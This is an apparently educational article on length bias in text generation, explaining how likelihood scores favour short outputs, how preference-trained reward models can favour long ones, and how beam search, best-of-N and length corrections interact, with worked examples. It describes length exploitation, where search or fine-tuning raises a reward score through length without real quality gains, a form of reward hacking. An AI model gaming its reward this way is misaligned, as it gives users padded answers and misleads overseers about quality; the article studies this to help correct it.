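# Length exploitation and length correction in reward-guided text generation

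## How do language models and reward models score a text?

In reward-guided text generation methods, a language model generates candidate texts, a scorer scores each one, and a search program keeps the highest-scoring ones. The score can be the language model's own probability for the text, the output of a separate model trained on human preferences, or a mix of the two.

A model's score only approximates what a reader wants from a text, and the two often differ on length. Language model probabilities tend to favour texts that are too short, while reward models trained on preferences have often favoured long ones. A program that searches hard for a high score may therefore return a text that scores well because of its length and is otherwise no better than the alternatives. This is called length exploitation. Length correction covers the bonuses, penalties and rescalings that developers use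 to try to prevent it.

### The probability of a text

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The vocabulary includes an end-of-text token, and the text is finished when the program picks it. The model therefore assigns a probability to stopping at every step.

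Neubig (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "she went home". Its probability is a product of four factors: the probability of "she" at the start, of "went" after "she", of "home" after "she went", and of the end symbol after "she went home". The last factor fixes the length. Without it, the product would be the probability that a text begins with these words, however it went on. For a text $y$ of $T$ tokens, with the end-of-text token in position $T+1$, and a prompt $x$:

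$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T+1} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. If the four factors were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the sentence would have a probability of 0.003. Products like this shrink quickly. A text of 1,100 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each comes to $2^{-1100}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Programs therefore add logarithms:

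$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T+1} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This sum is the likelihood score. For "she went home" it is −2.30 − 1.61 − 1.20 − 0.69, or about −5.81 in natural logarithms. No probability exceeds 1, so no term in the sum is positive. A token that the model is certain of adds zero and every other token lowers the score, which is why the score favors short texts.

### Beam search

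Checking every possible text to find the one with the best likelihood score is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows 125 trillion strings of three tokens. The shortcut that requires the least computation is greedy search, which adds the most probable token at each step and never revisits earlier choices. Beam search keeps several partial texts at each step, extends each by every possible token, and retains only the best-scoring results. The number it retains is the beam width.

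A made-up model with a vocabulary of four tokens ("yes", "I", "am" and end-of-text) has to answer the question "Are you coming?" Its first-token probabilities are 0.5 for "yes", 0.4 for "I" and 0.05 for each of the others. After "yes", it gives "I" a probability of 0.4 and end-of-text 0.3. After either "I" or "yes I", it gives "am" a probability of 0.9. It stops after "I am" with probability 0.8 and after "yes I am" with probability 0.9. With a beam width of 2, the search goes as follows.

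| Step | Leading candidates and their likelihood scores | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "yes" (−0.69), "I" (−0.92) | Both stay; the other two tokens drop out at −3.00 |
| 2 | "I am" (−1.02), "yes I" (−1.61), "yes" + end (−1.90) | The first two stay |
| 3 | "I am" + end (−1.24), "yes I am" (−1.71) | The first is complete and leaves the beam; the second continues |
| 4 | "yes I am" + end (−1.82) | Complete |

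The program then compares the two finished texts and returns "I am". Greedy search would have chosen "yes" first and ended with "yes I am", the less probable answer. Within each step, all the candidates have the same number of tokens, so length affects the ranking only in the final comparison, where the texts can differ in length.

Beam search is not guaranteed to find the highest-scoring text, because it can drop a partial text that scores poorly early on even if that text has an excellent continuation. A wider beam reduces this risk but requires more computation.

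### Rewards learned from comparisons

A high probability means that a text resembles the model's training data, but the text may still be a poor answer. To measure quality, developers use a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. They usually train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where human annotators or another AI system have chosen the better one. They use pairs because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

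The usual design, which Lambert (2025) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from an existing language model and adds a small layer that produces one number from the model's internal state at the last token. The reward thus arrives once, after the whole response. To connect these numbers with the annotators' choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ depend on the gap between their rewards:

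$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

An answer's predicted chance of being preferred is 50% when the two rewards are equal, 73% when its reward is one point higher, and 88% when it is two points higher. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 when the rejected answer does, so training raises the rewards of chosen answers relative to those of rejected ones.

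The formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so adding five points to every answer to one prompt and subtracting three from every answer to another leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a popular way of training on preference pairs without a separate reward model, states formally that two reward functions yield the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. They also yield the same best model under the standard training objective. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly warns against reading a raw reward as an absolute measure of worth. For example, a recipe with a reward of 4 is not necessarily a better answer than a piece of legal advice with a reward of 2. Plots of reward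 against length that pool many prompts have the same problem, since some of the scatter may come from shifts that the comparisons don't determine.

A shift in reward cancels only if it is the same for every answer to a prompt, so a preference for length does not cancel. If a reward model in effect adds a hundredth of a point per token, an answer that is 100 tokens longer than another gains one point over it from length alone.

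### Best-of-N

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N. The program samples N complete responses from the language model, drawing each token at random according to its probability, and returns the response with the highest reward. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, classifies best-of-N as an inference-time method because it does not change the language model's weights. The language model's probabilities affect which responses are sampled but are not used to choose among them.

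Only the order of the rewards matters for best-of-N. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues more generally that a reward model needs only to rank responses correctly, so any order-preserving transformation of the true reward would work. Correct ranking is not enough when a program adds the reward to another quantity, because the sizes of the gaps between rewards then matter too.

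### Adding reward to probability

Many methods add the reward score to the likelihood score, a practice that comes from training, where developers fine-tuning a language model on a reward usually maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the tuned model has drifted from the original (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Without the subtraction, the model may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book.

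This problem has an exact solution, and Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, use it to steer a language model without retraining it:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y) - \log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model and $\pi$ the steered one. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. It is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cannot affect their order, and a program that wants the top-scoring text can look for

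$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \left[\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\right]$$

The number $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts relative to the base model's log-probability. When $\beta$ is large, the reward has little effect and the search returns text that is probable under the base model, but when $\beta$ is small, the reward dominates. Suppose a reward model gives "I am" 1.0 and "yes I am" 1.5. At $\beta = 1$ the totals are −0.24 and −0.32, so "I am" scores higher. At $\beta = 0.5$ they are 0.76 and 1.18, so the longer answer scores higher. Doubling every reward would have the same effect as halving $\beta$. Some papers, such as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), instead multiply the reward by a weight $w$, which is equivalent to $1/\beta$, so a large $w$ means strong steering.

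The solution describes a distribution to sample from, and picking its single most probable text is an additional step. At $\beta = 1$, sampling between the two answers would return "I am" about 52 times in 100. A search for the maximum would return it every time, however small the difference in probability.

### Where the reward acts

Rewards can apply to whole responses, single tokens or reasoning steps (see the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, Wu 2025). Best-of-N is the standard example for whole responses.

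Token-level guidance applies the reward while the text is being generated. For each possible next token, the program adds a weighted reward for the text so far to the token's log-probability, then samples or picks a token based on the result. However, most reward models are trained only on complete responses. Scoring partial responses with them takes little compute, but Xu and colleagues trace inaccurate rewards in earlier methods to this practice. Other methods generate and score a full response for every candidate token, which takes far more compute. *GenARM* instead trains a reward model whose output is a sum of token log-probabilities, so each token has its own reward. This is possible because subtracting the constant $\log \sum_z e^{r(x,z)}$ from all the rewards for a prompt, where $z$ runs over every possible response, turns any reward into a log-probability without changing how responses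 to that prompt compare.

For mathematics and similar tasks, the natural unit to score is the reasoning step. A process reward model scores each step of a partial solution. In the version Lambert presents, a training label at the end of each step marks it as correct, neutral or incorrect. Beam search can then extend each partial solution by a few possible next steps and drop the branches with poor scores. The step scores can also rank finished solutions if they are combined into a single score. Wu lists systems that multiply the step scores and systems that take the lowest one, and taking the mean is also possible. Because solutions differ in their number of steps, the choice of method also affects how length influences the ranking.

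### Length bias and length exploitation

Length bias is a scorer's tendency to rate texts of equal quality differently depending on their length. It can favor longer or shorter texts. Length exploitation occurs when search or training raises the score by changing the length of the text, without a matching gain in quality.

The condition about quality is important because a longer answer may deserve its higher score. Liu and colleagues reproduce a pair from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on the answers of many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another took 33 words to name Cyril Ramaphosa, which was correct at the time, and recommend checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, and a reward model that scores it higher has made no mistake. But we can't tell from the label whether the annotator chose it for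 the correct name, the caution or the fuller reply. A better test for length bias would compare the 33-word answer with just "Cyril Ramaphosa", though even then one could argue that the caution adds some value.

A correlation between reward and length is not by itself a fault. Some of it probably reflects real differences in quality, since explanations, worked steps and caveats all take up tokens. Length and quality are hard to separate. For example, a well-known prompt for language models acting as judges, which Lambert quotes from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, includes instructions to consider the depth and level of detail of the responses and, a few lines later, to disregard their length.

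A reward model's length bias may do little harm until a search selects for high reward. The reward model described earlier adds a hundredth of a point per token. For two equally good answers, it predicts a 55% preference for the longer one when they differ by 20 tokens, and 95% when they differ by 300. Suppose one in fifty of the language model's samples runs 300 tokens over the usual length without being any better. With N = 1, best-of-N returns the only sample whatever its reward, so the bias has no effect on the output. The chance of including at least one overlong sample is 8% with N = 4 and 87% with N = 100. If one is included, a normal-length candidate has to be more than three points better, apart from length, to beat it.

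## Why does searching for the most probable text give short outputs?

Adding a token never raises a text's likelihood score, so a text that stops early has few losses. One of them is large, because a trained model gives the end-of-text token a low probability while the answer is plainly unfinished. But if that loss is smaller than the total of the many small losses in a complete answer, the unfinished text scores higher, and a search for the most probable text returns it.

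The search can give short outputs even when the complete answers are good. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) gave a Chinese–English translation model a headline about a bombing that killed four people in Thailand and computed the highest-scoring translation at each of several lengths.

| Tokens | Likelihood score | Best translation of that length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.91 | (empty) |
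| 4 | −9.22 | Four people died |
| 8 | −10.37 | In Thailand, four people died. |
| 12 | −9.60 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. |

The 12-token translation is fluent and close to the original. It scores higher than the best 8-token one, so a longer text does not always score lower. But the empty text is more than five times as probable as the 12-token translation, even though sampling from the model would produce it only about once in 2,700 attempts. The model spreads the remaining probability over a vast number of other texts, including many acceptable translations, and each has a probability below 1 in 2,700.

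Longer answers are more likely to be less probable than an empty output, because each added token lowers the total log-probability. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) examined a German–English model in which human reference translations had an average log-probability of −0.40 per token, while stopping at once had a log-probability of −8.94. At that rate, the empty output becomes more probable than the translation once the translation reaches 23 tokens.

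### How a wider beam finds the early ending

A narrow beam usually misses the early ending because it drops that candidate at the first step. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, show this with a sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing. At the first step, the empty translation scored −10.1 and ranked 622nd among the candidates, so a beam of 10 discards it but a beam of 1,000 keeps it. Its score then stays at −10.1 because it is finished, while the scores of unfinished translations keep falling. By the third step, the correct translation already scored lower than the empty one.

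Murray and Chiang describe the score of an early ending as a budget. A complete translation can beat an empty one only if its total loss stays within that budget, which the model has to set before it has generated any of the sentence. The same comparison recurs at every later step, with a truncated sentence in place of the empty one.

### The evidence from machine translation

In the statistical translation systems that preceded neural ones, a wider beam typically gave better translations, with diminishing returns. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) found that widening the beam in neural systems eventually lowered quality in almost all cases. Across eight language pairs, the best beam width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100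 and penalizes output that is too short, and they identified shorter translations as the main cause of the decline. Dividing the model's score for each translation by its length moved the best width to between 30 and 50 for most pairs, but quality still fell beyond that point. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (Yang, Huang and Ma, 2018) gave the effect its name.

Murray and Chiang tested much larger beams. These are their results for Russian–English translation with no length correction, with a fixed bonus per word, and with division by length.

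| Beam width | BLEU, uncorrected | Output length ÷ reference length, uncorrected | BLEU, word bonus | BLEU, divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 | 0.90 | 26.5 | 26.2 |
| 150 | 22.5 | 0.81 | 26.5 | 26.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.31 | 25.7 | 25.3 |

At a beam width of 1,000, 37.3% of the uncorrected outputs were empty. Either correction recovered nearly all of the 21-point loss, which is strong evidence that length caused most of it. Two other results support this. On sentences of up to ten words, the uncorrected system lost less than 2 points at the widest beam. In addition, an English–French system produced outputs that were slightly too long at width 10. Widening the beam to 100 brought its length ratio down to 1.00 and raised BLEU from 25.8 to 26.1. At width 200, the ratio fell to 0.92 and BLEU fell to 24.3.

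Even a beam of 1,000 examines only a tiny fraction of the possible texts. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, searched exactly for the most probable translation. Their program starts with the score of a translation from beam search, then explores other texts branch by branch, abandoning a partial text once its score falls below the best complete text's score so far. Adding tokens can only lower a score, so no continuation of an abandoned text could score higher than the best one found.

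On 2,169 English–German sentences, beam search with a width of 10 failed to find the model's most probable translation 57.7% of the time, but achieved a BLEU score of 30.3. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, had a BLEU score of only 2.1. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, including almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. With a larger and better model, it was still empty for 25.8%.

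Banning the empty translation did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required outputs to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the most probable outputs were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source. But when they fixed the length to match the human reference, exact search did slightly better than beam search, with a BLEU of 37.9 against 37.0 on the 48% of sentences they used for this slower test. So among texts of the right length, the most probable one was a good translation. Yoshida and colleagues later found the same when they directly inspected such texts of up to 12 tokens.

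### Is the fault in the model, the search or the objective?

Stahlberg's review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) distinguishes search errors, where the program fails to find the highest-scoring text, from model errors, where the model gives a worse text the higher probability. Removing search errors makes the outputs even shorter, so they cannot explain the short outputs, and in practice they benefit the user. Researchers still disagree about whether the model's probabilities are wrong or the most probable text is the wrong thing to search for.

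**Local normalisation.** At each step, a language model's probabilities for the next token sum to 1. Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, met the brevity problem in a system that suggested chat replies, and blamed the way training works on such step-by-step probabilities. Take a correct reply $y^+$ of $\ell$ tokens and a wrong reply $y^-$ that consists of a single token. The correct reply's lead in total score is

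$$\big[\log P(y^+_1 \mid x) - \log P(y^-_1 \mid x)\big] + \sum_{j=2}^{\ell} \log P(y^+_j \mid x, y^+_{<j})$$

Training compares the two replies directly only at the first token, in the square brackets. Once the correct token is much more probable there, training gains little from widening the gap. The sum that follows is always negative and becomes more negative with length, so it can cancel the gap. The effect is larger for prompts like "How are you?", where many replies are correct and each continuation gets only a share of the probability.

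They tested this on artificial data in which the most probable long sequence had a true probability of 0.54 and the one-token alternative 0.4. A model trained without regularisation, the usual penalty on large parameter values, ranked the two correctly. With a moderate penalty, it ranked the short sequence first whenever the long one had more than two tokens. On two sets of real conversations, 27% and 21% of the wrong predictions were cases where the model gave the correct reply a higher probability at the first differing token but a lower total probability. The mechanism therefore occurs in real data, but on these figures it accounts for a minority of the errors. Its share of the errors grew with length, and wider beams reduced accuracy only for the longer replies.

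Murray and Chiang also blame local normalisation, a problem they call by its older name, label bias. If a model gives the beginning of a text too much probability, the probabilities of all its continuations must still sum to 1, so later steps cannot correct the mistake. A finished text doesn't divide its probability among continuations, so an overrated ending keeps all of it. Sountsov and Sarawagi had already denied that label bias applies here, and Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, agree with them. In the strict sense, label bias affects models that produce words before receiving the whole input, whereas a translation model receives the whole source sentence at the start. Murray and Chiang accept this difference and maintain only that a model can still give a beginning the wrong probability, so the disagreement is partly about what "label bias" means.

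Step-by-step probabilities can represent any distribution over texts, so local normalisation makes a short text more probable than it should be only if the estimated probabilities are also wrong. Murray and Chiang therefore expected the problem to be worse in models trained on less data, but their results are mixed. When the beam width rose from 10 to 150, the Russian–English system lost 2.4 BLEU points with all the training data, 3.6 with half of it and 1.9 with a tenth.

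Shi and colleagues found that a translation model overestimated the probability of ending the text immediately. They had removed every pair with an empty sentence from their English–German training data, so the end-of-text token should have been among the least probable first tokens. But their German–English model gave it a log-probability of −9.41, compared with −17.67 for the least probable token. They attribute this to the use of a single token to end sentences of every length, which makes the token so common overall that the model gives it some probability even in positions where it never occurred.

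To test this, they gave each sentence length its own end token. With a beam of 512, the share of empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. They also exempted the new tokens from label smoothing, a training technique discussed below, so the experiment changed two things at once. But turning label smoothing off and keeping the single end token still left 43% of outputs empty, so the separate tokens probably caused most of the drop. With the separate tokens, outputs were still only 74% as long as the references.

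To reduce overfitting, developers of translation models commonly use **label smoothing**, which trains the model to give the correct token a probability of about 0.9 instead of 1 and to share the other 0.1 across the whole vocabulary. Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, point out that this also subtracts about 0.105 from the score for every token, since log 0.9 ≈ −0.105. It also guarantees the end-of-text token a minimum probability at the first step, which gives the empty text a minimum score. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a perfectly optimised model can't score any text longer than 121 tokens above the empty text, whatever the input.

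In the figures from Shi and colleagues, the longest translation that can beat the empty one is 22 tokens without smoothing and 18 with it. But smoothing is only part of the cause. When Liang and colleagues widened the beam from 4 to 200, English–German translation lost 2.8 BLEU points with smoothing and 2.1 without. English–French lost 3.5 with smoothing and 3.4 without, so it made almost no difference there.

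**Noise in the data.** Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfect model's most probable text can be bad. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction of the training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead. A good translation remains the most probable text as long as the bad examples make up less than a third of the data. But if the task is to write the abstract of a scientific paper, with $2^{100}$ equally good answers, a bad output becomes the most probable text once the fraction of bad examples exceeds about $8 \times 10^{-30}$, which it does in any real dataset.

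As this argument predicts, the most probable output of their translation model was empty more often for longer source sentences. The probability of the empty text fell as source sentences got longer, but it fell more slowly than the probability of any single good translation.

If developers filter out empty examples, as Shi and colleagues did, any remaining preference for empty text must be the model's error. Yoshida accepts this for strictly empty outputs in the thesis *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), but adds that datasets also contain translations cut off after a word or two. These are much harder to find and filter, and a model could learn from them that sentences sometimes end early. Noise can also make a bad output of normal length the most probable one. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Ott and colleagues found that beam search returned copies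 of the source sentence 2.6% of the time at width 1 and 3.5% at width 20, so length doesn't account for all of the damage from wide beams.

Eikema and Aziz question whether to search for the most probable text at all. The most probable outcome of a long random process can be very unlike its usual outcomes. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a process that yields A with probability 0.8 at every step. Over 100 steps, the most probable sequence is all As, but it would occur only about twice in ten billion runs. Nearly all runs contain roughly 80 As.

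Eikema and Aziz therefore judged translation models by random samples of their output. For six translation directions between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, the samples were reasonably close in length to human translations, while beam search outputs were usually shorter. In sets of 1,000 samples that included an empty text, it appeared 1.2 times on average. They conclude that the models have largely learned the right lengths and that searching for the most probable text distorts them.

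Their alternative, minimum Bayes risk decoding, draws a set of samples and returns the one most similar to the others on average. An empty text resembles none of the others, so it scores badly. With 30 samples, this method scored 26.0 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference, on test sentences in the low-resource languages, Nepali and Sinhala, compared with 24.3 for beam search. For English and German, it scored 34.4 and beam search scored 37.1.

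These findings are more compatible than the debate suggests. The German–English model gave an immediate ending a probability of about 1 in 12,000. If the true probability is almost zero, this estimate is an error, and Shi and colleagues were right to look for its source. But the error is far too small to noticeably change the average length of samples. It matters only because a search for the most probable output compares this probability with that of one particular 20-word sentence, which is about as small.

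Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, tried to find an objective that narrow beam search does maximise. They define the surprisal of a token as its negative log-probability, $u_t(y_t) = -\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, and search for the text with the highest value of

$$\log P(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_t \Big(u_t(y_t) - \min_{y'} u_t(y')\Big)^2$$

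The second term penalises any token that is much less probable than the best one available at that step. When $\lambda$ is very large, the highest-scoring text is exactly the one greedy search returns, and a version for sets of texts reproduces beam search. An early ending scores badly because all its surprisal comes from one token. If the end-of-text token has a surprisal of 9.4 and the best first token a surprisal of 1, the penalty is about 71$\lambda$, while a sentence of moderately probable tokens has hardly any penalty. With objectives of this kind, exact search performed about as well as beam search on standard translation tests.

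Quality still falls with wide beams when a system uses length corrections, so Meister and colleagues regard them as a patch. However, the remaining loss can be small. In Stahlberg and Byrne's slower test, dividing scores by length raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search.

### What holds for current language models

The most probable output of a general-purpose language model can also be empty. Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable response of Meta's LLaMA-7B to each of 1,000 instructions. It was empty for 70.7% of them. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. The prompts that still had an empty response after fine-tuning were mostly open-ended, while those that had a non-empty response from LLaMA were mostly factual questions with a single answer.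 This pattern would be expected if having many good answers splits the probability among them, leaving each less probable than an empty response. Some of the non-empty responses were also useless, such as repetitions of the prompt.

These models are small and old by 2026 standards. Current assistants have had much more instruction training, so their most likely output is probably empty less often, but the argument from noise applies to any model whose task allows a vast number of good answers.

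Chat systems seldom search for the most probable text, so most users would not notice this effect. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), sampling is now more common for open-ended text, and beam widths of 2 to 5 are usually enough when developers use beam search. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, finds that greedy search is still widely used. Greedy search stops early only if the end-of-text token is the most probable token at that step.

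Beam search remains standard in translation. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) gives the usual beam width in production systems as 4 to 10 and lists a bias towards short outputs as a limitation of the method. Within that range, a wider beam often does no harm. *Salute the Classic* (2024), which revisits Koehn and Knowles's challenges, tested a language model fine-tuned for German–English translation. A wider beam raised BLEU and hardly changed a second metric that compares meaning. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports that a beam of 7 improved the translation model NLLB-200's output in about half of 124 target languages.

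A wider beam can even prevent truncation. *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026) describes a translation system for a variety of Nawatl, an Indigenous language of Mexico, that cut some words off in the middle. Widening the beam from 4 to 8 removed the truncations in the paper's tests. The full words had better total scores, but the narrow beam dropped them before their advantage showed. Widening the beam shortens the output only when the shorter text has the higher score.

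A wide beam can also reduce quality for reasons other than length. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) studied beam search on reasoning questions with three 7-billion-parameter models. They attribute the harm to noise in the scorer. As a program compares more candidates, it becomes more likely to pick one whose score is too high by chance. When they scored candidates by perplexity, a measure based on the average log-probability per token, no beam width gave any benefit. A drop in quality at large widths is therefore evidence of a brevity problem only if the outputs also get shorter.

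The clearest recent example of a bias toward short outputs comes from recommendation systems in which a language model reads a customer's purchase history and generates the title of the next product. The system can generate only titles in the catalogue, so its outputs are never empty or truncated. In *LBR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided the products in Amazon datasets into five groups by title length, each with an equal share of the purchases the system was meant to predict. Ranking by likelihood strongly favoured the groups with short titles, and *LBR* warns that this could encourage sellers to shorten titles artificially.

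Dividing the score by title length biased the recommendations towards long titles instead, and could make them less accurate. Once the first few words of a long title have identified the product, the catalogue allows few continuations, so the model predicts the remaining tokens with near certainty. These tokens barely lower the title's likelihood, but they count in full towards the length by which the program divides the score.

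## What do length normalisation and length rewards do in beam search?

Searching for the most probable text without correcting for length produces outputs that are too short, so developers usually change the score used to compare finished texts. The corrections differ in how much they reward length, and most also reward tokens that add nothing.

Suppose a program has three candidate translations of one sentence. Text A has 4 tokens and a likelihood score of −4, but it leaves out half of the sentence. Text B has 10 tokens and a score of −7, and is the translation a reader would want. Text C is B followed by ten repeated tokens, each of which lowers the score by only 0.1 because repetition is often easy to predict. It has 20 tokens and a score of −8. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that ending a text doesn't change its score.

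| Score used for the final comparison | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −4 | −7 | −8 | A |
| Sum divided by length | −1.00 | −0.70 | −0.40 | C |
| Google's formula, exponent 0.6 | −3.14 | −4.04 | −3.40 | A |
| Sum plus 0.6 per token | −1.6 | −1.0 | 4.0 | C |
| Sum plus 0.6 per token, for at most 10 tokens | −1.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 | B |

### Dividing by length

The simplest length normalisation divides the likelihood score by the number of tokens $|y|$:

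$$s(y) = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

*Breaking the Beam Search Curse* calls this the most widely used correction, since it has no setting to tune. The correction assumes that a good text loses about the same amount per token whatever its length. An extra token raises the average score whenever it loses less than the average so far. B's tokens lose 0.7 on average, so each repeated token, which loses 0.1, improves the score, and C scores highest. The catalogue titles in the previous section had the same problem.

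Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, began with this formula. They then divided by $|y|^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and usually got the best results with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.7. Their final version was

$$s(y) = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{lp(y)}, \qquad lp(y) = \frac{(5+|y|)^\alpha}{(5+1)^\alpha}$$

plus a coverage term, described below. With $\alpha = 0$ this is the plain sum. The added 5 reduces the differences between short texts: B is 2.5 times as long as A, but $5+|y|$ is only 1.67 times as large. An exponent below 1 assumes that the total loss of a good text grows more slowly than its length.

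At $\alpha = 0.6$, A scores highest, as it does under the plain sum. C scores above B because, at B's length, adding a token raises the score if it lowers the sum by less than about 0.28. Once $\alpha$ passes 0.68, C also scores above A. B doesn't score highest at any value of $\alpha$, so tuning the exponent only changes whether the program returns A or C, both of which are bad texts.

### The "length_penalty" setting

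Many developers encounter length normalisation as the `length_penalty` parameter in Transformers, a software library. According to the library's documentation page, Hugging Face's *Generation*, the program raises the text's length to the power of this parameter and divides the score by the result. The score is a sum of log-probabilities, which are negative, so dividing by a larger number brings it closer to zero. A positive `length_penalty` therefore favours longer texts and a negative one favours shorter texts, the opposite of what the name suggests.

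The default is 1.0, which is plain division by length. Hugging Face's version 4 documentation lists this value. The version 5 documentation lists no default, but the library still fills in 1.0 when generation starts. The setting affects only beam-based generation, not greedy search or ordinary sampling. A separate parameter, `exponential_decay_length_penalty`, is a penalty in the usual sense and grows once the text passes a chosen length.

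The library's formula lacks Google's added 5, so the same exponent can select a different output. With an exponent of 0.6, A scores highest under Google's formula, but dividing by $|y|^{0.6}$ gives −1.74 for A, −1.76 for B and −1.33 for C, so C wins. Copying an exponent from a paper into the library can thus change the output from too short to too long.

A positive exponent favours long texts only when the score is negative. A score that mixes log-probability with a learned reward may be positive, and dividing a positive number by length favours short texts. If a reward model gives all three texts a reward of 10, at a weight of 1, the totals are 6, 3 and 2, the averages are 1.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the text with the highest average changes from C to A. Training a reward model on pairwise comparisons does not determine a constant added to every reward, so length normalisation makes the ranking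 depend on an arbitrary number.

### A fixed reward per token

Adding a length reward avoids that problem, because a constant added to every text cancels when the program compares them:

$$s(y) = \log P(y \mid x) + r\,|y|$$

Statistical translation systems added a fixed reward $r$ for each token before neural ones did. Using it assumes that a token in a good text lowers the log-probability by about $r$, whatever its position. Developers use the same formula with a negative $r$ when they subtract a length penalty from a learned reward.

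A per-token reward $r$ above 0.5 ranks B over A, since B's six extra tokens lower its likelihood score by 3 points in total. But any reward above 0.1 means that each repeated token raises the total score. C overtakes A when $r$ passes 0.25, before B does, so B never ranks first. On a plot of likelihood score against length, the straight line from A to C is at −5.5 at 10 tokens. B is below it at −7, and a fixed per-token reward can never select a text below such a line. If the repetition continues, each further repeated token adds 0.5 points at $r = 0.6$, and only a limit on length stops the score from rising.

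Bahdanau, Chorowski and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Attention-based Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, built a speech recogniser that transcribes recordings character by character. For each character, an attention mechanism gives every short slice of audio, called a frame, a weight for how much the model draws on it, and these weights sum to 1. The search scored each transcript by adding the recogniser's log-probability, 0.5 times the log-probability from a separate language model, and a reward of 1 per character. Without the reward, the language model dominated and transcripts that were too short scored best.

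With a large reward, the search could improve its score indefinitely by going back over the recording and transcribing it again. The recogniser assigned a lower probability to jumping backwards, but the reward for the extra characters outweighed this. Bahdanau and colleagues stopped the repetition by letting the attention reach back only 0.4 seconds instead of about 4. *Sequence-to-Sequence Speech Recognition with Time-Depth Separable Convolutions* (2019) similarly rewards each token but discards any candidate whose attention moves too far from its previous peak.

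### A reward that stops at the expected length

Huang, Zhao and Ma (2017), in *When to Finish?*, instead limit how many tokens can earn the reward:

$$s(y) = \log P(y \mid x) + r \min(|y|, L)$$

Here $L$ is an estimate of the right length. It is the length of the source sentence multiplied by 1.27, the average ratio of English to Chinese length in the development data. If $L$ is 10 in the example, B and C get the same reward, so B leads C by one point at any $r$. B also beats A once $r$ exceeds 0.5.

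When $r$ is very large, the formula effectively picks the most probable text among those with at least $L$ tokens. This is sensible because Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable translation of the right length was usually good. But the correction depends on how accurately $L$ is estimated. If $L$ were 15, the first five repeated tokens would also earn the reward, and B plus five repetitions would score higher than B. If $L$ were 6, B would earn too little for its extra words and would need an $r$ above 1.5 to score higher than A.

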